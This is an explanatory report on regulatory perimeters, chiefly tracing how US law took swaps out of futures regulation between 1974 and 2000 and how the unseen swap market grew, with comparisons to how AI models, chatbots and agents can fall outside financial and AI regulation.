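# How new AI products and contracts can fall outside regulation before their risks are visible

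## What a regulatory perimeter is and how a product comes to lie outside it

A regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary around the activities, products and firms that a regulator may supervise. Legislatures draw it, usually with existing products in mind. An agency can demand records, write rules and punish breaches within the perimeter. It can do little about products outside it except warn the public, and it may not know how big the market for them has become.

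The idea of a regulatory perimeter comes from financial regulation, as does the best-documented case of a product outside it. Swaps are private contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a rate, a price or an event. In 2000 Congress barred the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), from regulating large parts of the swap market. Lockwood (2020), in *From bombs to boons*, puts that market at the core of the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies now sell models in forms that many laws did not anticipate, and risks might build up unseen there too.

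### What brings a product inside

Government and Parliament set the remit of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave. The *FCA perimeter report* (2026) lists 29 issues at the edge of that remit, and these illustrate five kinds of trigger.

The most familiar trigger for regulation is an activity. A Treasury instrument of February 2026 creates seven regulated cryptoasset activities, and the FCA will regulate firms that carry them on. The trigger can also be a product. The FCA regards the yes-or-no bets on financial events that it has seen to be binary options, which firms may not sell to retail customers, while the Gambling Commission regulates similar bets on football matches. Some rules attach to a particular firm. The Treasury can designate a company that many banks rely on, such as a cloud provider, as a "critical third party", and the financial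 regulators may then oversee it. Other rules depend on the customer, so a £20,000 business loan is inside the perimeter if the borrower is a sole trader but not if it is a limited company. Rules can also depend on place. The FCA regulates firms that pursue compensation claims for customers, but not when they do so in Northern Ireland.

Firms can avoid regulation that relies on a single trigger. The IMF (2014) illustrated this with a grid of four activities and three types of firm. Rules that cover one type of firm miss an activity that moves to another type, and rules that cover one activity miss firms that switch to a neighbouring activity. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that combining both kinds of rule helps offset the weaknesses of each. It suggests activity-based rules when an activity can fail even if the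 firms performing it survive, and entity-based rules when the failure of firms brings the activity down.

### Futures, swaps and the ways AI is sold

A futures contract obliges its holder to buy or sell a set amount of something at a set price on a set date. A miller who worries that wheat will become more expensive can fix December's price in June. Futures traditionally trade on exchanges with standard terms, so buyers and sellers have only the price to settle, and everyone can see it. A clearinghouse stands between them and takes on the risk that one of them will not pay. *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that under the US futures law of that name, a futures contract had to trade on an exchange to be legal and enforceable.

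An over-the-counter (OTC) derivative is one that two parties negotiate privately, and swaps are the best-known kind. In a hypothetical interest-rate swap, a company pays a bank a fixed 5% a year on $10 million, and the bank pays the company the market rate on the same sum. The $10 million, called the notional amount, is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands. If the market rate is 6%, the company owes $500,000 and the bank owes $600,000, so the bank pays the difference of $100,000. If the rate is 3%, the company pays the bank $200,000.

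In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, who made up the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, gave $80 trillion as the notional amount of OTC derivatives at the end of 1998, compared with $13.5 trillion for exchange-traded contracts. They cautioned that a swap's notional amount measures neither its value nor its riskiness. They also observed that parties to the simplest swaps often no longer negotiated the terms, so these swaps were already becoming more like standardised futures.

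AI companies sell the same model in several forms. In an app, such as a chatbot, the developer deals with the user directly. An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, and that company builds the product and finds the customers. With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples and the developer trains the model further on its own machines, to change the model's behaviour or add an ability. An AI agent plans and takes actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction.

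A customer can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, and the developer need not know what the customer wants it for. Wang and colleagues also argue that general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation. The same model can screen tenants, draft legal documents and write children's stories, and the features common to all those uses tend to be technical, such as the model's size and the computing power that went into it. These features are easy to measure but are often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses, which brings the rule closer to the harm but requires regulators to find and supervise many more companies.

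### Four ways of being outside

A product can escape supervision in four ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because each needs a different remedy.

An exclusion is a provision in a statute that puts a product or person outside the law altogether. UK law excludes trustees who are only carrying out their general duties. The FCA has seen consumers lose money on high-risk investments held in trusts, and it encourages the government to tighten the regime because it cannot do so itself.

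An exemption relieves a product of some or all duties under a law that still covers it. In January 1993 the CFTC exempted a broad group of swaps from nearly all of the Commodity Exchange Act, but kept the provisions against fraud and manipulation for any swaps that were legally futures. An agency can usually narrow an exemption it has granted. When the CFTC asked in 1998 whether the OTC market needed regulation, some market participants feared that the exemption was at risk, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets.

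A gap exists when no rule covers a product because nobody foresaw it. For example, deposit aggregators are websites that place a saver's money with several banks. Running one is not in itself a regulated activity, but a saver who also has an account directly with one of those banks can exceed the compensation limit without realising it.

A product can also go unsupervised even though the law covers it. The FCA has found firms promoting "warranties" and "service contracts" that it thinks are really insurance, which only authorised firms may sell. It says this is not a regulatory priority this year.

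A product outside the rules and one that is covered by them but unsupervised look much the same to a customer, but their legal consequences can differ. FCA guidance warns that some agreements could be unenforceable if a firm makes them without the authorisation it needs. Someone who bought unlicensed insurance may therefore have a legal remedy even if the regulator has not acted. The user of a deposit aggregator cannot make the same argument, because nobody has broken a rule.

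General-purpose chatbots are a hard case. The FCA's position in March 2026 was that people who ask ChatGPT or Claude for help with financial decisions are not receiving regulated advice and are not covered by the Financial Ombudsman or the compensation scheme. A model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice, however, is likely to be inside the perimeter. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), the solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's conclusion about general-purpose tools. He concedes that there are genuine legal complications but thinks the position needs serious scrutiny.

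Parliament has not excluded chatbots and the FCA has not exempted them, so they either fall into a gap or carry out a covered activity that nobody supervises. The answer depends mainly on the tools' purpose. The FCA relies on the fact that companies have not set them up for financial advice, but a user may read the same words from a general chatbot as from a dedicated advice service, and may act on them in the same way. If the FCA is right, regulating the chatbots would require a change to the perimeter, whereas on Fatchett's reading the agency could act under existing law. The FCA's reading is probably the more natural one for a tool that nobody markets for finance, but it gets weaker with every financial feature a company adds. The agency may not regard the matter as closed, since in July 2026 it was considering whether such tools should come under oversight, as Scottish Legal News reported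 in *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*.

AI agents make the classification even less stable. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), some agentic products may need authorisation at launch, and others may evolve until they need it. A software update could therefore bring a company inside the perimeter.

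### Why firms redesign products to stay outside

Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully redesigning or relocating an activity so that it faces lighter rules while its economic substance stays the same. For example, Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that US regulators would class it as a light truck, which had less burdensome environmental requirements. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives this example and classifies ways of getting around the EU AI Act.

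A simple model describes the decision. Let C be the compliance cost that a redesign would save, and R the cost of the redesign, including any sales lost because the new version is worse. Let p be the chance that a regulator or court treats the new version as covered after all, and F the penalty if that happens. The firm redesigns when

C > R + p × F

Suppose a firm sells software that recommends investments. It could replace each recommendation with a ranked list, hoping that a list does not count as advice. The figures here are invented, and the penalty F is £6 million throughout.

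| Situation | C | R | p × F | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement (p = 10%) | £2.0m | £0.5m | £0.6m | Redesign |
| Stronger enforcement (p = 30%) | £2.0m | £0.5m | £1.8m | Comply |
| Stronger enforcement, stricter rules | £3.0m | £0.5m | £1.8m | Redesign |

The bottom row is the difficult one for a legislature, because making the rules stricter raises C and can therefore undo the effect of better enforcement.

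The model is crude and leaves out reasons for wanting to be inside the perimeter, such as the trust that customers place in an authorised firm. But it does show why being outside the perimeter is weak evidence about a product's risk. No term in the model measures harm to anyone else, so a firm has the same motive to redesign a harmless product as a dangerous one.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some systems into compliance with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000, and top fines of €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Even a free redesign that saved a firm €400,000 in compliance costs would be worth the risk of a €35 million fine only if the firm put the chance of that fine below about 1%. Fines this large give firms good reason to follow the letter of the law, but do much less to discourage a redesign that really does take a product outside the law's wording.

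Redesign is cheapest when a legal test has several parts and all of them must be met. Under UK guidance, in a 2012 text that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) keeps online, a firm checks whether it is acting by way of business (or managing the assets of an occupational pension scheme), whether its activity involves a specified investment, whether it is a regulated activity, and whether the firm carries it on in the UK. One "no" can be enough to take the firm outside the perimeter. R is therefore the cost of removing whichever element is cheapest to remove. The invented firm above might lose £5 million by giving up investments or £3 million by moving abroad, but it needs to spend only £0.5 million on ranked lists.

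A test of this sort helped keep some swaps outside futures regulation. The Commodity Exchange Act did not define a futures contract, so courts had developed their own definition. In 1989 the CFTC announced that it would not regulate certain swaps as futures, partly because they lacked features such as standardised terms and a clearinghouse. Yew and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen under the AI Act, whose definition of an AI system requires some autonomy. A company could add a "human veneer", meaning a person who nominally makes the decision while the software advises, and then argue that the system has no autonomy. People tend to over-rely on such advice, so the risk might hardly change. Yew and colleagues are hypothesising about what firms could do, and they acknowledge that there is so far little documentation of firms doing it.

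Multi-part tests can also work in a regulator's favour. To qualify for the CFTC's 1993 exemption, a swap had to meet all four conditions: the parties had to be institutions or people of a certain financial size, the terms could not be standardised, each side's creditworthiness had to matter to the deal, and it could not trade on an exchange-like facility.

### Goodhart's boundary problem

The economist Charles Goodhart applied similar reasoning to whole markets in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). He argued that effective regulation penalises those inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside, so business moves to the unregulated. On this view, some movement of business out of the regulated sector is a sign that a rule is working. A supervisor who sees nobody trying to avoid a rule should wonder whether it has any effect.

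Money flows out of the regulated sector most strongly in good times, when returns outside the perimeter are visibly higher and few people worry about safety. In a crisis, depositors and lenders move their money from unregulated firms back to protected ones, and the unregulated firms have to sell assets quickly at whatever price they can get. Britain went through a version of this in the early 1970s. Much property lending had moved to "fringe" banks outside the system, partly because of controls on the main banks. When property prices collapsed in late 1973, the fringe banks collapsed too. The Bank of England organised a rescue, and the Banking Act 1979 extended the perimeter to all banks.

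Regulating every firm alike, or none, would remove the boundary, but neither is realistic, so any effective rule creates the problem. It is less clear how much of the problem applies to AI. The outward flow needs only a difference in cost, which AI rules can create. But the sudden return flow depends on creditors who can withdraw their money, and customers of an AI service have nothing obviously equivalent to withdraw.

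### When being outside matters

The FCA has no data on how many claims firms operate in Northern Ireland. It also generally has no information on the foreign firms that serve UK clients under an exclusion for overseas persons. It might therefore be among the last to learn of problems in either group.

Plenty of business sits outside a regulatory perimeter without much harm, sometimes by design. Successive UK governments have chosen to leave most commercial lending unregulated. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the London office development, British supervisors were relieved that domestic banks had not. After 2008, stricter bank rules sent some lending and leverage to funds and other non-banks. Pessoa (2026), in *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, argues that this did not necessarily make the financial system worse and may have spread the sources of funding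 more widely, though it moved risk to places that bank supervisors find harder to see.

For swaps, and now for AI, being outside the regulatory perimeter can delay the discovery of risk or be harmless. Which of these happens depends largely on whether anyone other than a regulator can see the risk building up, and on whether the people who would bear the losses are the ones who signed the contract.

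## How swaps were taken out of US futures law, 1974 to 2000

Congress and the CFTC took swaps out of US futures law in stages. In 1974 Congress wrote a law broad enough that it might cover swaps. The CFTC later promised not to apply the law to them, and Congress then let the agency turn that promise into a formal exemption. In 2000 Congress itself excluded most swaps from the law.

### The 1974 Act and the Treasury Amendment

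Until 1974 the Commodity Exchange Act applied to a list of farm products. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of that year created the CFTC and expanded the definition of a commodity to nearly all goods, services, rights and interests on which people traded futures, then or later. An interest rate or a currency could now count as a commodity. Congress kept the rule that futures must trade on a licensed exchange, and it gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over them. A private contract that turned out to be a future was therefore illegal, and no other federal agency could permit it.

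The Treasury asked for an exception before the bill passed. Banks already traded currencies with one another for future delivery, and the Treasury did not want a futures regulator supervising them. The resulting clause, the Treasury Amendment, excluded foreign currency, government securities, mortgages and a few other instruments from the Act, except for futures sold on a "board of trade" (roughly, an exchange). The CFTC therefore could not act even against fraud in the excluded markets.

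Lockwood sees this amendment as the start of a legal distinction between "sophisticated" investors, who need no regulator, and everyone else. But the clause lists products without mentioning who trades them. That became a problem when firms began taking the public's money to trade currencies. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dunn v. CFTC* that currency options were "transactions in foreign currency", which, according to the CFTC's chronology, left the agency with no jurisdiction over them. By then the Treasury was asking Congress to let the CFTC protect retail buyers of currency products. It had requested the exclusion for banks, but people selling to amateurs were using it too.

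### A contract without a category

In 1981 IBM owed money in Swiss francs and German marks and wanted to owe dollars instead. The World Bank wanted to borrow francs and marks because interest rates on them were lower, but it had already borrowed heavily in both markets. So the World Bank borrowed dollars, and each agreed to cover the other's payments. This was the first swap to attract wide attention.

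Swaps did not clearly fit the rules for futures, securities or loans, and Lockwood cites research that found they escaped scrutiny through the 1980s for that reason. The main risk was being classed as a future. *Dissent of Commissioner West* (1990), an opinion by a member of the CFTC, lists three features that courts generally looked for in a future: the parties agree today on a price for later delivery, they do so mainly to take on or shed price risk, and they usually close the contract with an offsetting trade instead of delivering anything. Standard terms and a clearinghouse also pointed towards a future, but neither was essential, and judges were supposed to look at the purpose of each contract. Swaps served a similar purpose to futures but had different mechanics.

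Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999, gave Congress an example of how similar swaps and futures could be (Born 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*). A company with floating-rate debt can protect itself against rising rates by selling a series of interest-rate futures timed to match its payments, so that gains on the futures cover the extra interest. It can also sign a swap in which it pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one. Either way, the company ends up with a fixed rate.

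The Treasury Amendment arguably covered currency swaps, but it did not obviously cover interest-rate swaps, which followed soon after and grew into most of the market.

The label mattered because a judge could undo a signed swap by ruling that it was an illegal off-exchange future. In the $10 million swap described earlier, the company owes its bank $200,000 a year when rates fall, or $2 million over ten years. Such a ruling might let the company escape the whole debt. Lincoln (2012), in *Unregulated Derivatives Trading Fueled the Lending Frenzy and Pushed the Financial System*, a chapter written for a consumer group, says swap dealers wanted an exemption because they feared this outcome. A dealer could lose more than one debt, since it would have signed similar contracts with many other customers.

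### The 1989 policy statement and the Brent oil case

The CFTC responded in July 1989 with a policy statement that offered swaps a safe harbour. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the document that later set off the dispute with the Treasury, lists its five conditions:

- The parties tailored the terms individually.
- They could not trade out of the swap as they could on an exchange.
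- No clearinghouse or margin system (deposits against losses) stood behind it.
- They entered into it in connection with a line of business.
- Nobody marketed it to the general public.

Financial dealing counted as a line of business, so banks qualified. The statement covered only swaps that the parties settled in cash.

The CFTC did not yet have the power to exempt futures from the requirement to trade on an exchange, so it could only announce that it would leave these swaps alone. The announcement did not legally exclude or exempt them, and a judge hearing a private dispute did not have to agree with it.

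A lawsuit about oil soon made that risk look real. In December 1985, Transnor, a Bermuda company, had agreed to buy two cargoes of North Sea crude at an average of $24.50 a barrel, for delivery the following March. By the end of March the price had fallen to $13.80. Transnor refused the cargoes and sued several oil companies, alleging that they had conspired to push the price down. The companies argued, among other things, that US futures law did not govern their conduct. In his opinion in the case, *Transnor (Bermuda) v. BP North America Petroleum*, Judge Conner (1990) wrote that 95% of trades in this "Brent" market were for speculation or hedging and did not call for actual oil. He found that some of the contracts were futures under US law.

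That made them illegal, because nobody had traded them on a US exchange. Traders had regarded them as forward contracts, which are ordinary commercial sales with a later delivery date. Congress had excluded forwards from futures law since 1921. Some traders asked the CFTC for help, and in September 1990 a majority of commissioners issued an interpretation that treated the contracts as forwards.

West dissented. Between 1983 and 1988, oil companies made only about a third of the trades, while investment banks and trading companies made about 57%, so many of the parties were neither supplying oil nor obtaining it. Exxon wanted the CFTC to accept that a contract could be a forward even if nobody intended to deliver. The Chicago Board of Trade, which ran a regulated exchange and had a commercial interest in the outcome, argued that Brent deals were exactly what Congress had meant to regulate.

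West also checked whether the ruling had harmed the market. Trading reportedly dipped afterwards, but volume in April 1990 was still higher than in April 1989, and it rose from June to July and again in August. Swap dealers had no direct stake in the ruling, which concerned oil, but they could see from it that one private lawsuit might reclassify an established market.

### Congress creates an exemption power

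President George H. W. Bush signed the Futures Trading Practices Act on 28 October 1992. It allowed the CFTC to exempt contracts, expressly including swaps, from the requirement to trade on an exchange and from almost every other requirement of futures law. Before granting an exemption, the agency had to find that only "appropriate persons" would take part, that the exemption would not hinder its own work or the exchanges' work, and that it served the public interest. The agency could attach any conditions it chose.

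Both sides later quoted the conference report on the bill. In 1998 the SEC pointed to a passage about giving "certainty and stability to existing and emerging markets". Born pointed to one about enabling the CFTC to "respond to future developments". The two passages conflict only if certainty requires that an exemption never change.

The CFTC exempted swaps on 22 January 1993, along with certain securities and deposits that had a futures-like component. It backdated the swap exemption to October 1974, so existing swaps were covered as well as new ones. An individual needed more than $10 million in assets to take part. A company needed the same, or a net worth of $1 million if the swap was connected with its business. The exemption banned standardised terms and central trading to stop an unregulated exchange from developing under it. It also meant that the CFTC did not have to decide whether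 swaps were futures, and the agency never ruled on the question.

A second exemption, which energy companies had requested, followed on 20 April 1993 for certain energy contracts. It was looser than the swap exemption because it dropped the provisions against fraud, and Commissioner Sheila Bair voted against it for that reason.

Everyone at the time seems to have understood that the CFTC could revise the exemptions it had granted. In 1994 the President's Working Group told Congress that the agency's authority to reconsider exemptions and add conditions "can always be drawn upon". Two of the group's four members, Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve and Arthur Levitt of the SEC, were still in office in 1998.

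### Born's 75 questions

By mid-1997 the notional amount of the main types of swap was $28.7 trillion, up 154% since the end of 1994. Their market value was much smaller, perhaps $860 billion. Some swaps had become more standardised and the London Clearing House wanted to clear them, but the exemption allowed neither. A swap that broke the exemption's conditions might again be an illegal futures contract.

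The GAO had also counted 360 substantial losses among companies and public bodies that used derivatives, 58% of which involved complaints about how dealers had sold the product. About half of the users the GAO surveyed believed that their dealer owed them a duty of care in some or all transactions, but dealers' guidance described the relationship as arm's-length unless the contract specified otherwise.

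Born raised the subject with the other regulators in April 1998. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes handwritten notes of the meeting from the files of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Nobody knows who took the notes, and the wording may not be exact. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin described the financial community as "petrified" and warned that if Born asked for public comment, the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. He also said he disagreed only with how the agency was proceeding, not with the substance of what it was doing. Greenspan worried that the market might move to London, and that once regulators started changing the rules they could not put the cork back in the bottle. Born thought Rubin was asking her agency not to uphold the law.

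Born went ahead, and on 7 May 1998 the CFTC published a "concept release", a document an agency uses to ask for views before it has proposed any rule. Born and two other commissioners voted for it and one, Barbara Holum, voted against. Some of its 75 numbered questions were about whether the agency should loosen its exemptions, for instance by allowing clearing. Others were about whether dealers should have to meet capital requirements, disclose risks to customers and keep records of their trades. At that point the CFTC did not require any records or reports from the market. It could still punish fraud and manipulation, but had little routine information to help find them. Six large dealers had set up voluntary reporting, and most of them listed their twenty biggest exposures every quarter without naming the other party.

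In the release, the agency gave assurances that existing exemptions remained in force, that any new duties would apply only to future contracts, and that it had "no preconceived result in mind". Holum agreed that a review was appropriate but objected that the questions strayed into forms of regulation that might not suit a private market.

Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) issued a joint statement the same day, expressing "grave concerns" and seriously questioning the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction. In the version on the Treasury Department's website (1998), they added that they were prepared to seek legislation. Greenspan also told a television interviewer that day that nobody would fully know how vulnerable the derivatives market was until "we have it really tested".

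### The bills to stop the CFTC

On 5 June the three officials sent Congress a bill. It would have temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps, given some legal protection to swaps based on company securities, and ordered the President's Working Group to study the market for a year. A separate House bill, H.R. 4062, went further. Born (1998) objected in House testimony that it would make the CFTC get the Treasury Secretary's approval before acting on OTC derivatives, which would end its independence in that area.

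On 30 July, Born argued to the Senate Agriculture Committee that the Treasury's bill would restrict what her agency, the CFTC, could do in a crisis, and that no other regulator could act in the part of the market where the CFTC had exclusive jurisdiction. The bill might also stop enforcement cases. In 1994 the CFTC had issued an order against an affiliate of Bankers Trust for fraud in selling swaps to Gibson Greetings, a greeting card company, and she thought the bill would have prevented that order. The bill would also leave the SEC and a Treasury bureau free to finish their own new rules on derivatives, although its supporters said it would freeze every regulator's position.

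She was scathing about the proposed study. In March Rubin had told senators that the Working Group would not examine sales practices in the swaps market, because it had no budget and each agency should decide its own role. Four months later, three of the group's four members wanted it to carry out a much larger study.

Lawrence Summers, then Rubin's deputy, argued the opposite to the same committee. He accepted that the CFTC had raised legitimate questions, but objected that by considering whether to regulate swaps, the agency implied that it had the power to do so. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, it would have that power only if swaps were futures. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, he argued that everyone had let the market grow for ten years without deciding whether swaps were futures.

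### How good was the case for leaving swaps alone?

The argument from legal certainty was strongest for swaps based on shares and corporate bonds. A 1982 accord between the SEC and the CFTC banned most futures on individual securities, and the CFTC could not grant exemptions from it. If those swaps were futures, they were void, and only Congress could fix that. The argument was much weaker for ordinary interest-rate and currency swaps. The 1993 exemption protected them whether or not they were futures, provided that they met its conditions. Where swaps in the market no longer met those conditions, the natural remedy was to update the exemption, and the CFTC had asked how to do so in its concept release.

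Trade groups made a broader version of the argument. The SIA (1998), which represented securities firms, told the CFTC that a swap was not a future just because it was economically similar to one, and that Congress had kept the decision for itself. The first point had some legal support, since courts had never treated a contract's purpose as the only test. But Born could answer the second by citing the 1992 Act, in which Congress had told the CFTC to decide which swaps to exempt and on what terms.

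Summers also argued that the parties to swaps were largely sophisticated financial institutions that could protect themselves against fraud and the other party's insolvency. Banking or securities regulators already supervised most of them. He also thought there was little room to manipulate interest rates or currencies in the way traders had sometimes manipulated grain, which is in limited supply.

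The record of the 1990s is mixed on this. Procter & Gamble was hardly a naive customer, yet it accused Bankers Trust of fraud over swaps. Orange County, California, went bankrupt after derivatives losses. But injured parties did use the courts, and Merrill Lynch agreed to pay Orange County $400 million. The argument's larger weakness is that it covers only the people who sign the contract. A pension fund's members or a bank's other creditors may lose money on swaps they never agreed to, however sophisticated the fund or bank is. Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser, raised the example of a pension plan in an internal email and complained that the Treasury had given such concerns "only the most cursory nod".

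Swaps business could plausibly have moved to London. Britain's Financial Services Act of 1986 had made financial derivatives enforceable whether or not they traded on an exchange, and the industry's standard contract let the parties choose English or New York law. Moving a swap to London could be as easy as changing a clause and booking the trade in another office. But Summers relied on what market participants had told the Treasury as evidence that business was actually moving, such as a report that a software company had chosen Britain for a new product. Born said that her staff had seen no disruption and that officials from the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve had been unable to cite any to the House a week earlier. Britain had kept its rules against fraud and manipulation in these markets, as Lockwood notes, so Congress could have matched British law without removing the equivalent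 American rules.

Summers thought that anyone who wanted more regulation had to show the need for it. That default is reasonable in most markets but was awkward here, because the agency had no reports from the market and was asking whether it should collect some.

### The moratorium

In July the CFTC agreed to issue no new swap rules before Congress reconvened in 1999, except in an emergency. In September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large swap positions, nearly failed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded its creditors to put in $3.6 billion.

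The episode changed Born's position. In May she had said she had an open mind about whether the market needed new rules. In a November speech, *Regulatory Responses to Risks in the OTC Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) concluded that "more transparency is clearly necessary", because no federal regulator had received reports on the fund's OTC positions.

In October, however, Congress had already put a six-month moratorium on CFTC action into a spending bill, saying that the Working Group needed time to study derivatives and hedge funds. The near-failure thus strengthened the case for an inquiry, but Congress gave that inquiry to the Working Group, where Born's three opponents outnumbered her. The moratorium still allowed the CFTC to grant exemptions, and in March 1999 the agency exempted swaps cleared through the London Clearing House from most of futures law. Born left office that year.

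### The Working Group's report of 1999

The chairmen of the Senate and House agriculture committees asked for the study in late 1998. At a Senate hearing on the completed study, the Senate chairman said the reasons were Russia's default, the hedge fund's near-collapse, and the prospect that the CFTC "might seek to unilaterally regulate these instruments".

The Working Group issued unanimous recommendations in November 1999. William Rainer, who had replaced Born, signed for the CFTC. The group proposed that Congress exclude financial swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. It largely repeated Summers's reasons: these parties did not need the same protections as retail investors, manipulation was unlikely, and doubt about whether swaps were enforceable itself created risk. It also wanted Congress to permit regulated clearing, because a clearinghouse could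 reduce the damage if one party failed. It did not want the exclusion to cover swaps on commodities in finite supply, because traders might be able to corner those commodities.

In 2000 the CFTC began to do some of this on its own authority. CFTC (2000) proposed dropping the ban on standardised terms, allowing clearing, and preventing anyone from cancelling a swap solely because it had broken the conditions of the exemption. For most swaps these changes would have removed the danger that had troubled dealers since the 1980s, and the agency would have kept its power to revise the rules. But the new rules could not help with swaps on securities, because of the 1982 accord, and dealers could not be sure that a future chair would leave them in place.

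### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act

Congress superseded those proposals in December 2000 by passing the Commodity Futures Modernization Act as part of a large spending bill, which President Clinton signed.

The Act excluded derivatives on interest rates, currencies, credit and other financial measures from nearly all of futures law if the parties were "eligible contract participants" and did not trade on an exchange-like facility. Eligible participants included banks, funds, wealthy individuals and companies with more than $10 million in assets. Another exclusion covered individually negotiated swaps on almost anything except farm products. The CFTC lost its power to pursue fraud in the excluded swaps.

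Congress gave the SEC a narrow role. It declared that swaps based on securities were not themselves securities, but let the SEC pursue fraud, manipulation and insider trading in them. It also barred the agency from requiring reports or records as a precaution against fraud, which made fraud harder for the SEC to detect.

Congress went beyond the Working Group's advice on energy. Although oil and gas are in finite supply, the Act freed contracts on them from most regulation when large parties traded them privately or on electronic platforms reserved for big commercial firms. Critics later called this the "Enron loophole", after the energy company that ran such a platform. Strictly, it was an exemption, because the CFTC kept its powers against manipulation and some of its powers against fraud. The agency could not withdraw the exemption because Congress had written it into the statute.

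For excluded swaps, the Act also overrode state laws on gambling and "bucket shops", businesses that took bets on market prices without placing real trades. Many states had banned both. A swap between two parties with no other stake in the price can look much like a bet, and a losing party might have asked a state court to treat it as one. Congress had already overridden these laws in 1992 for swaps that the CFTC exempted. States could still apply their general laws against fraud.

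After the Act, no agency had the job of watching the swap market as a whole, but some law still applied. Bank supervisors still examined the banks that dealt in swaps, and contract law applied as before. The Act also set up a regime for derivatives clearinghouses, as Born (2001) notes in *International Regulatory Responses to Derivatives Crises*, but clearing was optional. Lincoln reports that Michael Greenberger, who ran the CFTC's trading and markets division under Born, wrote that "almost no law applied to this market" after the Act, which is slightly too strong.

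### From exemption to exclusion

For a typical interest-rate swap between a bank and a large company, the two regimes compare as follows.

| | Exemption of 1993 | Exclusion of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised terms | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Fraud | CFTC could act if the swap was legally a future | CFTC could not act |
| New conditions, such as reporting | CFTC could add them by rule | Only Congress could add them |
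| If the swap broke the conditions | It might be an illegal future | Still enforceable between eligible parties |
| State gambling laws | Did not apply if the swap met the conditions | Did not apply |

The fourth row contains the legal certainty that dealers had been asking for since the 1980s. Congress provided it through a separate provision, which stopped eligible parties from escaping a contract merely because it failed to meet the terms of an exclusion or exemption. Congress could have enacted that provision, fixed the 1982 problem for swaps on securities, and left the rules in the second and third rows unchanged. Dealers would then have had enforceable contracts, and the CFTC could still have asked for reports.

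An exemption would not have protected swap dealers from a later CFTC with different views, because the agency could have revised it when the market changed. Summers had treated the mere possibility of new regulation as legal uncertainty, and only an exclusion removes that possibility.

Under the exemption, the CFTC could start an inquiry on its own initiative, and its opponents needed an Act of Congress to stop it. After the 2000 exclusion, reporting or capital rules for excluded swaps required an Act of Congress, and supporters had to argue for it without the data those rules would have produced. Congress did not pass such an Act until 2010.

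## How risk in the excluded swap market grew unseen

US futures rules required anyone with a large position to report it to the CFTC. Exchanges quoted prices publicly and revalued every position at least once a day, and traders posted margin against losses. The firms that handled their trades also had to hold capital, enough money of their own to absorb losses. Born (1998) pointed out in *The Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management L.P.* that most swap traders had no comparable duty to report their positions or post margin.

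That was already true under the 1993 exemption. The 2000 exclusion took away the CFTC's power to introduce such duties later.

Swap dealers had private rules. Their trade association, ISDA, supplied standard contracts. Lockwood argues that these helped stave off public regulation by making the market seem able to govern itself. Many parties also agreed to post collateral when a swap moved against them. Stulz (2009), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis*, cites an ISDA survey in which such agreements covered 30% of derivatives contracts in 2003 and 63% in 2007. But each pair of firms negotiated its own terms, and neither firm knew what the other had promised to everyone else.

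### From $72 trillion to $684 trillion

The *Central Bank Survey of Foreign Exchange and Derivatives Market Activity 1998* (1999), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, put the notional amount of OTC derivatives at $72 trillion in mid-1998. BIS's *Regular OTC Derivatives Market Statistics* (2008) put it at $683.7 trillion in mid-2008, which is growth of about 25% a year. The US exclusion cannot explain all of this increase, because the figures are global and the market was already growing fast before 2000.

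Regulators therefore knew roughly how large the market was. What they lacked was a record of who owed what to whom.

The notional amount is a poor guide to the money at risk. The BIS also publishes the gross market value, which is the cost of replacing every contract at current market prices. It rose from $2.6 trillion in mid-1998 to $20.4 trillion in mid-2008, when it was about 3% of the notional amount. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the second half of 2008, the notional amount fell while the gross market value rose 66.5% to $33.9 trillion, as Langton (2009) reported in *OTC derivatives market activity tumbles in second half of 2008*.

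Double counting is part of the reason. Stulz describes a hedge fund that buys $10 million of protection against a bank's default. The dealer who sells it does not want the risk, so he buys the same protection from a second dealer, who buys it from a third, who buys it from another hedge fund. Only the two hedge funds are betting on whether the bank will default, but the four contracts have a combined notional amount of $40 million. JPMorgan Chase had almost $8 trillion of these contracts in 2008. It estimated that replacing the ones on which others owed it money would cost $44 billion, after offsetting its debts to the same firms and counting collateral.

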